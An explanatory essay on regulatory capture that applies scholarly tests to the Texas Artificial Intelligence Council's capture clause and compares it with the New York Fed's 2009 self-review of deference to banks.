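# Can an AI Oversight Body Monitor Its Own Capture by Industry?

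## What regulatory capture is and how it can be detected

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry steers a public body's decisions away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. The body may be an agency that writes and enforces rules, a legislature, or a council that only gives advice. Scholars have looked for capture in railways, broadcasting, banking and drug approval, and in recent years the term has become common in debates about artificial intelligence. In 2025 Texas House Bill 149 created the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council, both to clear obstacles to AI innovation and to "evaluate potential instances of regulatory capture". Whether the members of such a council could recognise capture, in other bodies or in their own, depends on what counts as capture and what evidence would show it.

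### From Stigler's theory to degrees of capture

The modern theory begins with the Chicago economist George Stigler, who concluded in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) summarise his argument that firms with concentrated stakes have stronger reasons to influence rules than consumers whose interests are dispersed. Suppose a rule costs a million customers $5 each and brings five firms $1 million each. The totals are equal, but no customer will give up a day to fight over $5, while each firm can afford a lobbyist. Stigler's own examples were truck weight limits and occupational licences, which keep competitors out.

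Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review distinguished two senses of "regulatory capture". In the narrow sense, regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that oversee them. In the broad sense, special interests influence any kind of state intervention. Only the broad sense covers an advisory council, but it also covers a great deal of ordinary persuasion. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss limit the term to cases where an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

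Moss and Carpenter also treat capture as a matter of degree. A safety rule might be worth 100 to the public, net of its costs, without industry interference. If industry pressure reduces that to 60, the capture is weak, because the public loses something but is still better off with the rule than without it. If the value falls below zero, the capture is strong, and the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. If they are right, an evaluator who reports only that capture exists has said little and has not made a case for abolishing the rule.

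Stigler described capture in which firms acquire rules that shut out rivals, but firms can also use capture to weaken rules or their enforcement. Carpenter and Moss call this "corrosive capture" and observe that most complaints about capture in recent decades have been of this kind.

### Bargains, shared outlook and control of information

In the traditional account of regulatory capture, officials trade favours for material gain. An industry offers campaign money or the prospect of a well-paid job (the revolving door between agencies and firms), or threatens a lawsuit. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled the official as a supervisor whom a firm can reward for keeping quiet.

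Cultural capture can happen without any bargain between regulators and industry. The legal scholar James Kwak developed the idea to explain why American bank supervisors loosened rules in the years before the 2008 crisis. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) argues that the financial sector won the agencies over partly by convincing them that deregulation served the public. He identified three mechanisms, which ProMarket has summarised: officials more readily adopt the positions of people they see as members of their own group, people they regard as higher in status, and people in their social networks. Officials may be unaware of this influence and can honestly deny that the industry has swayed them, so an evaluation that relies on asking them may miss it.

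Information capture works through an agency's dependence on facts and expertise that the industry supplies or controls. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the lawyer Wendy Wagner describes one version, in which participants err on the side of sending agencies too much information because Congress and the courts don't require any filtering. In a shorter version of the article, she adds that legal doctrines meant to keep decisions in the open reward those who overwhelm an agency with complex material, until only the best-informed insiders can follow what it is doing. Withholding facts from an agency can also make it dependent on the industry.

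### Carpenter's test, applied to an invented case

Carpenter and Moss set three requirements for a claim that capture has occurred, and Carpenter develops them in a separate chapter. The claimant should give a defensible account of the public interest, show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry deliberately pursued this shift, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

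Imagine that a state requires companies that sell AI hiring software to pay an independent auditor to test it every year. An advisory council recommends repealing the rule, and the legislature repeals it. The companies save money, and critics call the repeal capture.

The critics must first give what Carpenter and Moss call a "defeasible" account of what the public stood to gain from the audits, meaning one that evidence could refute. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests reading the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and, if they were challenged, the courts have upheld. Another possible benchmark is a comparison of costs and benefits. If the audits cost companies $40 million a year and save job applicants $60 million in wages they would have lost to faulty rejections, repeal leaves the public $20 million a year worse off. But if auditors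 catch so few faults that applicants save only $15 million, repeal leaves the public $25 million better off and is not capture, however hard the companies lobbied for it. An evaluator choosing between these figures needs the audit reports, error rates from before and after the rule took effect, and cost estimates from someone other than the companies.

The evidence must also be limited to what the council could have known when it voted. Kwak argues, writing about bank deregulation, that a bad outcome does not prove a policy was bad, because a policy's effects are only probable, and that reasonable people could have disagreed about many of the disputed decisions. The range of reasonable disagreement is also wide for AI. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked experts what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve and collected 14 distinct goals in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*.

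To show a shift, the critics need a baseline, such as earlier drafts of the recommendation, the council's past advice on similar rules, or the stated aims of the audit law. If a draft in March proposed cheaper audits and the final text in June proposed none, that change would need explaining. A single recommendation is still weak evidence of capture, because under the definition an industry must turn regulation in its favor "consistently or repeatedly". Ten recommendations, nine of which reduce the burden on the same companies, would be a better reason to investigate, though even that pattern could have an innocent explanation if the rules were bad.

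Industry action and intent are the hardest part to prove. Calendars and emails could show who met the council between March and June, and a comparison of texts could show whether a trade association's memo reappears in the recommendation. The evaluator would then have to check what else happened in those months. If the state auditor published a damning study of the audits in May, that study may have changed the council's mind, with or without the memo. Carpenter and Moss also require that the industry "actively and knowingly" push policy away from the public interest. If companies sincerely thought the audits worthless, it would be difficult to show that they met that standard without internal documents, which an advisory council with no power to demand them will probably never see.

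The case changes if no lobbyist approached the council during the drafting, but most of its members had spent their careers in software firms and assumed that audits only slow products down. That resembles cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss still require deliberate effort by the industry, so the evaluator would have to look further back, for instance at whether the industry had put those members forward. Without such effort, it is not capture by their definition, though the advice may be just as bad for the public. This gap matters in practice because someone who wants good advice from a council has reason to worry about a uniform outlook whether or not a firm arranged it.

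### Why advisory bodies are open to capture

The council in the example could not repeal anything, but an industry could still gain from capturing a body without binding powers, because advisers influence decision-makers at several points.

Advisory councils influence which issues legislators consider. Legislators have time for only a few, and a formal recommendation to repeal an audit rule puts repeal on their agenda while other matters, perhaps complaints from rejected applicants, stay off it. Councils also influence how legislators understand the evidence, since a legislator's staff may read the council's summary of the audit reports without opening the reports themselves. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", where they have more figures than anyone else. A council that accepts this framing of the debate passes it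 on to its readers.

Advisers also lend authority. When a public council asks for a law's repeal, it appears to speak for the state rather than for an interested party such as a trade association. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to become US attorney general, saw the value of this in 1892, when he wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. His reason was that the commission set up by the act "satisfies the popular clamor" for supervision, while the supervision was almost entirely nominal. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter is evidence only of what one interested observer predicted, although scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that the railroads had captured the commission.

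Wei and colleagues classify this kind of influence as indirect, because companies influence academics, think tanks or the media, who in turn influence policymakers. They add that the intermediary must actually affect policy. The evidence for an advisory council therefore includes the record of which recommendations a legislature or agency took up.

### Industry influence on AI policy

Wei and colleagues also produced an early list of the channels AI companies use to influence policy. In January and February 2024 they interviewed 17 experts from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. None was affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models at the time. They showed each expert a table of possible channels, invited additions, and asked which mattered most in AI policy. Six channels came up most often.

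| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems officials discuss, for example by warning that rules would lose an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, briefings, lobbying through trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research and supplying computing power that universities lack |
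| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts, such as the contents of training data, and publicising favourable ones |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Drawing on executives' technical reputation and social standing |
| Media capture | 7 | Shaping news coverage that policymakers then read |

Only one expert raised information overload, the form of information capture that Wagner had described. Most worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, so the group was mainly concerned with corrosive capture. The counts show how many experts thought a channel was important after seeing a list of possible channels, not how much any channel changed policy. Most of the interviewees did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time.

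*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justification in the articles, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16. The frequencies depend heavily on which articles the team read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection and in 3% of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. Two people labelled each article independently, and in 35 of the 100 they did not agree on any mechanism before discussing the article. The list is also broader than Carpenter's test would allow, since it includes companies' disregard of existing law, which may be serious misconduct without shifting any policy. Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to quantify the extent of capture.

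Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, extracted the citations from 2,664 public comments about AI that companies, universities, campaign groups and others had sent to ten US federal agencies. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. This is the opposite of what one would expect if companies were practising information capture, which means flooding agencies with technical material to gain influence over them. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of such capture.

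That correction is useful but limited. A citation count is a rough measure of complexity, and the researchers excluded reports attached to comments, which might contain bulky technical material. They also could not observe what officials did with the comments, but they cite Alexander Love's work on 854 federal rules of all kinds issued between 2017 and 2023. In roughly two-thirds of the places where agencies cited a comment, the binding text did not change. An agency's acknowledgement of an industry's argument is therefore poor evidence that the argument prevailed. Neither study measured the effect of private meetings, which leave fewer records than comments do.

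### Capture as an accusation

People with opposite aims allege regulatory capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the risk of capture as one reason not to have a central government regulator for AI. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, opposes technology-specific statutes partly because the largest technology companies are likely to shape them. Birhane and colleagues see capture in deregulation and want the public to treat it as an emergency. Wei and colleagues question whether some companies that allege capture are sincere, since their complaints seem to serve their own interests. A sceptic might conclude that people use "capture" simply to describe regulation, or a lack of it, that they dislike. The reviewer in Brookings' *What is regulatory capture?* described capture as a "rather undisciplined political idea".

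Carpenter concedes much of this. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, his chapter of the 2014 volume, he calls the evidentiary standards of the capture literature "rather low". Scholars have repeatedly inferred capture from agency decisions that matched what an industry wanted, though the industry's interest and the public's may have happened to coincide. Carpenter and Moss give the example of a US workplace standard for cotton dust. Large firms that had already complied stopped asking for changes, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi took this as a sign that they valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or broad public support would also explain why the firms stopped asking.

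They would keep the concept of capture but require stronger proof of it. They accept that they may miss some real cases, because they think false accusations are currently far more common. Kwak admits in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) that regulatory decisions always have more than one sufficient cause and that data on social ties are hard to find. The strict standard seems right for a scholar deciding what to assert in print. An official watchdog has a different job and could reasonably act on warning signs well short of proof, as long as it reports them as warning signs.

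There is no agreed list of such signs. In his ProMarket essay Carpenter notes the lack of metrics and, just as serious, of qualified people to apply them without bias. Courts are not well suited to the task, he writes, inspectors general (the internal investigators of US agencies) are already busy, and universities increasingly depend on corporate and government money. Any arrangement for detecting capture therefore has to settle four practical matters:

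1. Who evaluates? People whom the body appoints or pays have reasons to find nothing, and if they share its outlook they may not see what an outsider would.
2. What can they see? Minutes and final reports rarely show industry action and intent. Drafts, calendars and correspondence might.
3. Must they publish? An account of the public interest is open to refutation only if people outside the body can read it.
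4. What follows from a bad finding? Carpenter observes that officials tend to respond when others review their decisions against set criteria. If nobody has to answer the finding or change anything because of it, they have much less reason to.

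## The Texas Artificial Intelligence Council and its capture clause

The Texas House passed House Bill 149, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, by 146 votes to 3 in April 2025. The Senate passed an amended version by 31 to 0 in May, and the House accepted the changes by 121 to 17. Most of the act regulates particular uses of AI. For example, it bans developing a system with the aim of inciting self-harm, and it requires state agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The attorney general enforces these rules. The act also created the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council (the Texas council), a seven-member body that advises lawmakers and state agencies and has no enforcement power.

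### Eleven purposes

*Texas Artificial Intelligence Council*, chapter 554 of the state's Business and Commerce Code, lists the council's purposes. They fall roughly into the following groups, with each purpose numbered as in the statute.

| Aim | Purposes |
|---|---|
| Promoting AI | (3) identify laws and regulations that impede innovation, and recommend reforms; (4) look for ways AI could make state government more efficient; (5) advise state agencies on such uses; (11) recommend improvements to the regulatory sandbox |
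| Protecting the public | (1) ensure that AI systems are ethical and in the public's best interest; (2) ensure that they do not harm public safety or undermine individual freedoms; (6) evaluate potential regulatory capture; (7) evaluate technology companies' influence on other companies, and the use of AI to censor competitors or users; (8) advise the legislature on ethical and legal use |
| Gathering information | (9) study the regulatory environment for AI and publish the results; (10) receive reports on the sandbox |

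The count of five protective purposes to four promotional ones means little, because some purposes could fit either group. An improvement to the sandbox might be a stricter safeguard, and an evaluation of capture might lead to a call for fewer rules.

The difference in scope between purposes 2 and 3 matters more. Members may search all of Texas law for rules that impede innovation, but the statute directs them to the Penal Code and the state's product liability law when they look for threats to safety and freedom. A licensing rule too weak to protect patients would fall outside both. Members could still raise it under purpose 8, but they have no instruction to look for it. A diligent council might therefore recommend relaxing many rules and tightening few, even if no company had lobbied it. This makes capture harder to detect, because a long run of recommendations that favour industry would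 be weaker evidence of industry influence than it would be for a body with an even-handed mandate.

The council has a dual mandate, meaning it must both promote an industry and oversee it. Regulators of Japanese nuclear power and US offshore oil once had dual mandates too, but they had far greater powers than the council, whose oversight is only advisory.

### Testing AI without the usual licences

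The regulatory sandbox is a programme that lets companies test AI systems without the licences or registrations that Texas normally requires. The Department of Information Resources (DIR), the state's technology agency, must create it in consultation with the council. Its rules are in chapter 553, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2025).

A company might build a system that values houses, a job for which Texas licenses human appraisers. To test it under the programme, the company must give DIR a description of the system, an assessment of its benefits and possible effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, a plan for limiting any harm, and proof that it complies with federal AI law. If DIR and the agency that licenses appraisers both approve, the company can offer its valuations in Texas for up to 36 months, and DIR can extend the test for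 good cause. During the test, neither the attorney general nor a state agency may punish the company for breaking a rule that the programme has waived. The act's own prohibitions, such as the ban on intentional unlawful discrimination, still apply.

The company reports to DIR every quarter on the system's performance, its risks and consumer feedback. The council receives its reports from DIR. If council members find that the system poses an undue risk to public safety or breaks a law that the programme has not waived, they may recommend that DIR remove the company, but DIR makes the decision.

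A waiver is valuable to a company, and the council helps shape the programme that grants it. If companies pressed for broader waivers and the council recommended them, an evaluation of undue influence would have to cover the council's own advice. The council would also depend heavily on figures that companies supplied about themselves. This makes information capture possible, though the licensing agency may have its own data.

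### The words of the capture clause

Under Section 554.001(a)(6), the capture clause, a purpose of the council is to "evaluate potential instances of regulatory capture". The legislature added two examples: "undue influence by technology companies" and "disproportionate burdens on smaller innovators caused by the use of artificial intelligence systems".

The clause requires the council to "evaluate" but does not specify a method, a timetable or a result the council must produce. Members could comply with anything from an hour's discussion to a long inquiry.

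The phrase "potential instances" is more helpful to the council's members. An advisory council will rarely have the proof that Carpenter and Moss require, but its members need only find a potential instance. They can report warning signs, such as a draft that changed after private meetings, and leave the proof to others.

The act defines "artificial intelligence system", "consumer" and "council" for its chapters on AI, but it does not define "regulatory capture". Council members would have to choose a meaning themselves, and scholars disagree about the term. The two examples offer guidance but are not an exhaustive list, because under the Texas Code Construction Act the word "including" enlarges a term and does not limit it to the items that follow.

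The phrase "undue influence by technology companies" comes closest to the ordinary idea of capture, but it does not specify who is being influenced. It presumably refers to influence on government, because Purpose 7 separately covers technology companies' influence on other companies. Council members would also have to decide what makes influence undue, since the act does not protect anyone from ordinary persuasion.

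"Disproportionate burdens on smaller innovators" is a stranger example of capture, because a rule can burden small companies disproportionately even if no company influenced it. Stigler did describe firms that obtain rules to shut out rivals, and such rules burden small companies most. But suppose the legislature, against the wishes of large and small companies alike, required an annual audit that costs every AI company $50,000. That is 10% of revenue for a company that takes in $500,000 a year and 0.001% for one that takes in $5 billion. The audit would fit the words of the example, but it would be odd to call it capture. If the council recommended repealing the audit, it could report that it had acted on its capture mandate, and repeal would also save the large company $50,000.

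This example covers only one direction in which capture can push policy. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that AI companies would win weak rules or none. The council can examine that danger as undue influence, but the legislature gave it no example of the burdens that weak rules place on consumers or workers.

The closing limit, "caused by the use of artificial intelligence systems", is difficult to make sense of. Regulations burden small companies, and so do the costs of complying with them. The use of AI does not usually cause either. Perhaps the drafters were thinking of the legal duties that a small company takes on when it uses AI, though the words do not quite say so. The meaning also depends on how much of the sentence the limit governs. Courts sometimes attach a closing phrase only to the words just before it and sometimes to everything in a list, and there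 are three possibilities here:

1. The limit applies only to burdens. Influence by technology companies then counts however they exert it, including through lobbyists and campaign money.
2. It applies to both examples. Influence is then an example of capture only if AI caused it, as when a company uses a language model to send an agency thousands of comments under different names. Ordinary lobbying could still come in under the general term "regulatory capture", since the examples are not exhaustive.
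3. It applies to regulatory capture as a whole. Ordinary lobbying by AI companies then drops out, and very little of the subject remains.

The third reading would defeat most of the clause's apparent purpose, which is a good reason to reject it. But a member who did not want an inquiry could still rely on that reading, because chapter 554 also forbids the council to perform any duty the chapter does not grant.

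### Whether the council can evaluate itself

The capture clause does not name any public body, so it could cover the legislature, the attorney general, DIR or a licensing agency. It neither expressly includes nor excludes the council. Whether it permits the council to assess itself depends on what "regulatory capture" means and how far the closing limit extends.

Dal Bó's narrow sense of capture covers only regulatory agencies, so under it the clause would not apply to the council, which is not allowed to adopt binding rules. His broad sense also covers advisers and fits the clause better, because "undue influence by technology companies" can include pressure on an adviser. Under the broad sense, members could examine their own meetings, drafts and ties to companies if the closing limit applies only to burdens or only to the two examples.

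If the limit applies to capture as a whole, self-assessment covers only unusual cases, such as a council whose members drafted their recommendations with a company's AI system and picked up a bias towards that company from its output.

Even on the widest reading, members are allowed to evaluate the council but not required to. Chapter 554 sets no date for a self-assessment, gives no outsider the right to demand one, and does not require the members to publish it. Evaluating other bodies could also be awkward, because if technology companies had unduly influenced the governor or the leaders of the legislature, the members would be investigating the people who had appointed them.

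### How the drafts changed

The first public version of the bill, a draft from October 2024, had no capture clause. It would have created an eight-member council in the governor's office with power to adopt standards for ethical AI development. Representative Giovanni Capriglione's next version, HB 1709, included the clause. Digital Policy Alert's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act was reintroduced to State House* dates that bill's introduction to 23 December 2024. Capriglione filed its replacement, HB 149, on 14 March 2025, according to LegiScan's *TX HB149* (2025).

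| | October 2024 draft | HB 1709 | HB 149 as filed | HB 149 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task on capture | None | "Investigate and evaluate" | "Investigate and evaluate" | "Evaluate" |
| Closing limit | None | None | "Through the use of" AI systems | "Caused by the use of" AI systems |
| Power to make rules | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Members | 8 | 10, of whom 8 vote | 10, of whom 8 vote | 7 |
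| Home | Governor's office | Governor's office | DIR | DIR |
| Sandbox applications | Go to the council | Go to the council | Go to the council | Go to DIR |

The Texas bill HB 1709 would have given the council a major role in a much more demanding law. Companies that deployed high-risk AI systems would have had to report algorithmic discrimination to the council, the attorney general or the agency that regulated their industry. The council could have adopted guidelines for evaluating safety, privacy and fairness. Those powers would have made it an attractive target for companies. The bill's wording on capture ended at "smaller innovators" and did not mention the use of AI.

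The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, as Capriglione filed it in March, prohibited the council from making rules. It kept the duty to investigate but added the limit "through the use of artificial intelligence systems" to the capture clause and the neighbouring purpose on censorship. The limit makes more sense in the censorship purpose, because a company can plainly use AI to censor people. The March version also replaced the "risk assessment" that companies had to submit when applying to the sandbox with a "benefit assessment".

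The House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency's *Bill Analysis* shows "investigate" still in the clause, with the limit reworded to "caused by". "Investigate" was gone by 20 May and does not appear in the Senate committee's version of Capriglione's *H.B. No. 149*, which has the wording that became law.

Other changes also reduced what the council would see. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) describes the version the House passed, in which a company that corrected a violation had to notify the council to avoid a lawsuit. The Senate committee removed that requirement and cut the council from ten members to seven. It also had the council receive DIR's reports instead of monitoring the sandbox. But council members may now recommend a company's removal based on their own findings, whereas the House version left those findings to the agencies.

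The sponsors did not explain these changes in their statement of intent, and the drafts cannot show why anyone made them. It is also unclear how much the loss of "investigate" matters. The earlier versions did not give the council power to demand documents either, so it would have had a duty to investigate but few means of doing so. Still, the word would have given members a firmer basis for asking an agency to open its files.

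### Members, reports and powers

The governor appoints three members of the council and chooses the chair. The lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House appoint two members each. All seven must live in Texas and have knowledge of at least one of seven fields, including AI systems, data privacy, ethics, public policy and anticompetitive practices, but not consumer protection. The statute describes them as "members of the public", but chapter 554 does not bar an AI company's executives, investors or lobbyists from serving.

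Chapter 554 has no conflict of interest rule. Members do not have to declare their shareholdings to the council or withdraw from discussions that affect their employers, and no cooling-off period keeps them from joining a company they have just advised the state to help. The legislature dropped HB 1709's bar on members who held state or federal office, which would have excluded officials but not people from industry.

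The chapter also doesn't reserve a seat for consumers or create an adversarial seat, whose holder would argue the public's side against the industry. Texas has public counsels who do this in utility and insurance cases. It had also reserved expert seats on an earlier AI Advisory Council, which studied AI in state agencies. The Texas Legislature's *Tex. Gov't Code § 2054.622* (2023) required the governor to appoint one academic who specialised in ethics and another who specialised in AI. Capriglione knew that model well because he had written the bill that created the earlier council and had co-chaired it, according to the Texas Public Policy Foundation.

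The four members named in the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Appoints Four To Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council* (2024) served at the governor's pleasure. Members of the newer Texas council will serve staggered four-year terms, and no single leader appoints a majority. This gives them some independence from each leader, but little protection against cultural capture if all three appointing leaders prefer people from software companies.

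The council may issue reports to the legislature on the use of AI in Texas. The statute suggests compliance with state law, ethics, data privacy and security, and legal liability as subjects, but capture is not among them. Members could presumably still report on it, since a power to evaluate would be of little use without a way to convey the result. The safest place to do so is the study of the regulatory environment under purpose 9, the only one of the eleven purposes that calls for publication.

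The council cannot compel anyone to give it evidence. The Texas Legislature gave that power to the attorney general, who can demand information about an AI system after a consumer complains of a violation. Lobbying a public body is not such a violation, so the attorney general could not use that power to look for capture. Council members would have to rely on public records, lobbying registrations and whatever officials and companies chose to tell them.

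Money may also constrain the council. It can hire an executive director and staff, but it has to reimburse DIR for administrative expenses, and chapter 554 guarantees it no budget. Under section 9 of the act, a state agency does not have to carry out a mandatory duty in a year when the legislature has not specifically funded that duty. The only substantive task the council "shall" perform under chapter 554 is to run AI training programmes for state agencies and local governments. If money were short, members could postpone an evaluation of capture without violating any express requirement.

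### What general Texas law adds

Three general statutes might supply the missing safeguards, and each is uncertain to apply because the council only gives advice.

Under section 2110.002 of the Government Code, a committee that advises a state agency about an industry the agency regulates or directly affects must have a balance of members from that industry and consumers. But chapter 2110 covers only bodies whose primary function is to advise an executive-branch agency. The Texas council advises agencies on their use of AI and DIR on the sandbox, but its formal reports and its guidance on ethics and law go to the legislature. An appointing official could reasonably argue that the legislature is the council's main audience and that the balance rule does not apply. If the rule did apply, the council would have to include consumers but could still include industry members.

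Chapter 572 of the same code requires state officers to file personal financial statements with the Texas Ethics Commission, disclosing details such as income and shareholdings. The definition includes officers of a state agency who serve a term fixed by statute, which seems to fit the council's members, who serve four-year terms. It is less clear that they are officers at all, because Texas courts have generally reserved that word for people who exercise some of the state's power largely free from others' control, and an adviser may not qualify.

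Even if members had to file these statements, doing so would not require them to recuse themselves. A separate rule in Chapter 572 requires a board member with a private interest in a decision to declare it publicly and not take part. But that rule covers boards with policy direction over a state agency, which the council almost certainly lacks because it may not "interfere with or override" an agency's operation.

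The open meetings law, chapter 551 of the Government Code, requires public bodies to give notice of their meetings and admit the public. It applies when a body discusses business over which it has supervision or control, and the Texas attorney general's office has generally treated purely advisory bodies as not covered. The public information law, chapter 552, seems more useful to an outside investigator because its definition of a governmental body does not depend on supervision or control. A journalist could probably request the council's correspondence with companies, subject to exceptions for trade secrets and other confidential information.

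Members could voluntarily remove much of this uncertainty by publishing their financial interests, agreeing to recuse themselves when an employer's interests are at stake, and meeting in public. But a council already close to industry would have the least reason to do so, so voluntary practice is a poor substitute for a rule.

### The case for the council and against it

The sponsors, Capriglione in the House and Charles Schwertner in the Senate, argued that Texas could protect people while encouraging AI. Witnesses had told two House committees about AI systems that might compromise privacy, perpetuate bias or make mistakes that harm consumers. The sponsors responded with prohibitions, a sandbox and a council "to support innovation and oversee compliance", a phrase that appears in both the House committee's analysis and the Senate Research Center's analysis of the Senate version.

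The first half of that phrase fits the council well, but the second half overstates its role. The attorney general has almost exclusive authority over enforcement, and companies no longer have to tell the council when they correct a violation. The council can report on compliance if it chooses.

A supporter could also argue that the council's lack of rulemaking power is a merit, because a captured council could not impose a rule that serves industry and the legislature can ignore its bad advice. The capture clause also gives a member who is worried about capture a legal basis for putting it on the agenda, which members of many advisory bodies lack. These points have some force, although bad advice can still sway lawmakers.

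Critics on the other side thought the early bill gave the state too much control. Texas Policy Research's *HB 149 Legislative Priority* calls the filed version "far-reaching and prescriptive" and says the council has "significant authority", including investigative powers. That description suits HB 1709 better. HB 149 as filed in March already prohibited the council from making rules, and it required the council to investigate without giving it the power to compel evidence.

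Someone mainly concerned about capture would have the opposite objection to the enacted law, that the legislature gave the job to people who also have to recommend lighter regulation, and gave them no conflict-of-interest rules and no right to see documents. The vote count doesn't show whether the 17 representatives who voted against the final version had either objection.

Governor Greg Abbott was cautious for a different reason. In a message filed with the signed *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) on 22 June 2025, he noted that Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with federal funds at stake. He signed because it was unclear what federal law would ultimately require. He did not mention the council, but he promised to instruct state agencies to protect the funds if a ban passed.

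### A council without members

The act took effect on 1 January 2026. GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies* reports that in August Tony Sauerhoff, who heads DIR and is the state's chief information officer, told DIR's board that appointments to the council were still pending. The governor, the lieutenant governor and the speaker do not appear to have announced any since.

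Texas has moved faster on other AI work that is easy to mistake for the council's. The sandbox in GovTech's headline is a separate one for state agencies, created under Senate Bill 1964. Abbott has also appointed eight members to a different board, which guides the state government's own use of AI, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Appoints Eight To Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board* (6 November 2025). StateScoop's *Texas governor names AI advisory board members* (2025) reports that six of the eight were state officials and two were private-sector executives.

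The delay leaves DIR without the council it must by law consult on the private-sector sandbox. It also means there is no record yet from which to judge whether companies have influenced the council, or whether its members would notice. Unless the three leaders act soon, the legislature will begin its next regular session in January 2027 without the council's study of AI regulation or any evaluation of capture.

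## The New York Fed's report on its own deference to banks

The Texas council has no record yet, so evidence about self-assessment has to come from other public bodies. The closest precedent is a report that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) commissioned in 2009. The New York Fed is part of the US central bank and supervises several of the largest banks on Wall Street. Its president wanted to know why his staff had failed to see the 2008 financial crisis coming, and he was told that one reason was that they deferred too much to the banks.

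### An outside author and an inside team

William Dudley had recently become president of the New York Fed when he chose David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, to lead the inquiry. ProPublica, which investigated the episode with the radio programme *This American Life* in 2014, reported that Dudley gave Beim unlimited access on condition that the results stayed secret. Beim had studied the New York Fed's examination methods for it in 1997 and had spent 24 years as an investment banker, partly at a bank it supervised.

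In *Testimony of David O. Beim*, Beim (2014) recalled that Dudley asked for complete candour and assigned eight senior vice presidents to work with Beim through the summer. The team interviewed dozens of employees, and Beim could ask anyone anything. He thinks the secrecy helped because his colleagues did not need to hold back for fear of exposure.

This arrangement falls between self-assessment and outside review. Beim was not on the New York Fed's staff, but its president chose him, assigned his team and decided what would happen to the report. At a Senate hearing in 2014, Beim called the exercise "the Fed looking at itself" and said that most of the words in the report came from the team and its witnesses (Senate Banking Committee, *Regulatory Capture*, 2015).

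### Deference to superiors and to banks

The 27-page report described examiners who were afraid to speak up in case they made a mistake or contradicted a superior. Layers of managers had to agree on the examiners' findings, and this process often weakened them. Some managers acted as gatekeepers and used their authority to protect the banks they supervised. Some employees thought supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference" and had therefore been less aggressive in looking for problems and following up on them.

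One supervisor told the team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim quoted the remark in a footnote. According to his account in ProPublica, senior officers asked him to delete it without giving a reason, and he refused. An employee who depended on those officers for promotion would have found it harder to refuse.

The team also found that recognising a problem was easier than acting on it. Before the crisis, New York Fed staff had given long presentations on the risks building up in the financial system, but Beim said none of those meetings ended with a decision about what to do next.

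He recommended hiring expert examiners who would challenge accepted views, even if some had "disruptive personalities". He said managers should rate employees on their "willingness to speak up" and their "willingness to contradict me". Senior leaders would have to explain why the culture was changing and check that everyone went along with it.

Whether the report found regulatory capture depends on the definition. Beim told the Senate that he had found a great deal of what he calls the "weak form", in which a regulator does not strictly enforce rules that companies dislike. This is closer to Carpenter and Moss's corrosive capture than to what they call weak capture. Beim found no evidence that the New York Fed had put the banks' interests ahead of the public's. His findings on deference would not meet Carpenter's test, because they cover how the supervisors behaved, not what the banks did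 to cause it. They are still strong warning signs, and they came from people who had seen the supervision first-hand.

### Examiners who work inside banks

The New York Fed stations examiners in the offices of the largest banks. These examiners can question executives and follow the business throughout the year, which an annual inspection would not allow. Beim himself had recommended continuous monitoring in his 1997 study.

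Banks have to supply the information that examiners request, but Beim argues that examiners also need bankers to explain it. Around 1980, when he was head of investment banking at Bankers Trust, New York Fed officials asked him to teach them about swaps, then a new type of financial contract. After several hours with him, they still had only an elementary understanding compared with bankers who handled swaps full time. He says bankers explain more to examiners who collaborate with them and usually give confrontational ones only the facts.

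An examiner who needs such explanations has a reason to be agreeable. This is a form of information capture, although nobody is withholding documents. Daily contact adds the social pressures that Kwak described as cultural capture, and a bank may later offer the examiner a better-paid job. Beim believes that all bright mid-career regulators have some hope of such an offer. He did not test this, but even an honest examiner could have that hope.

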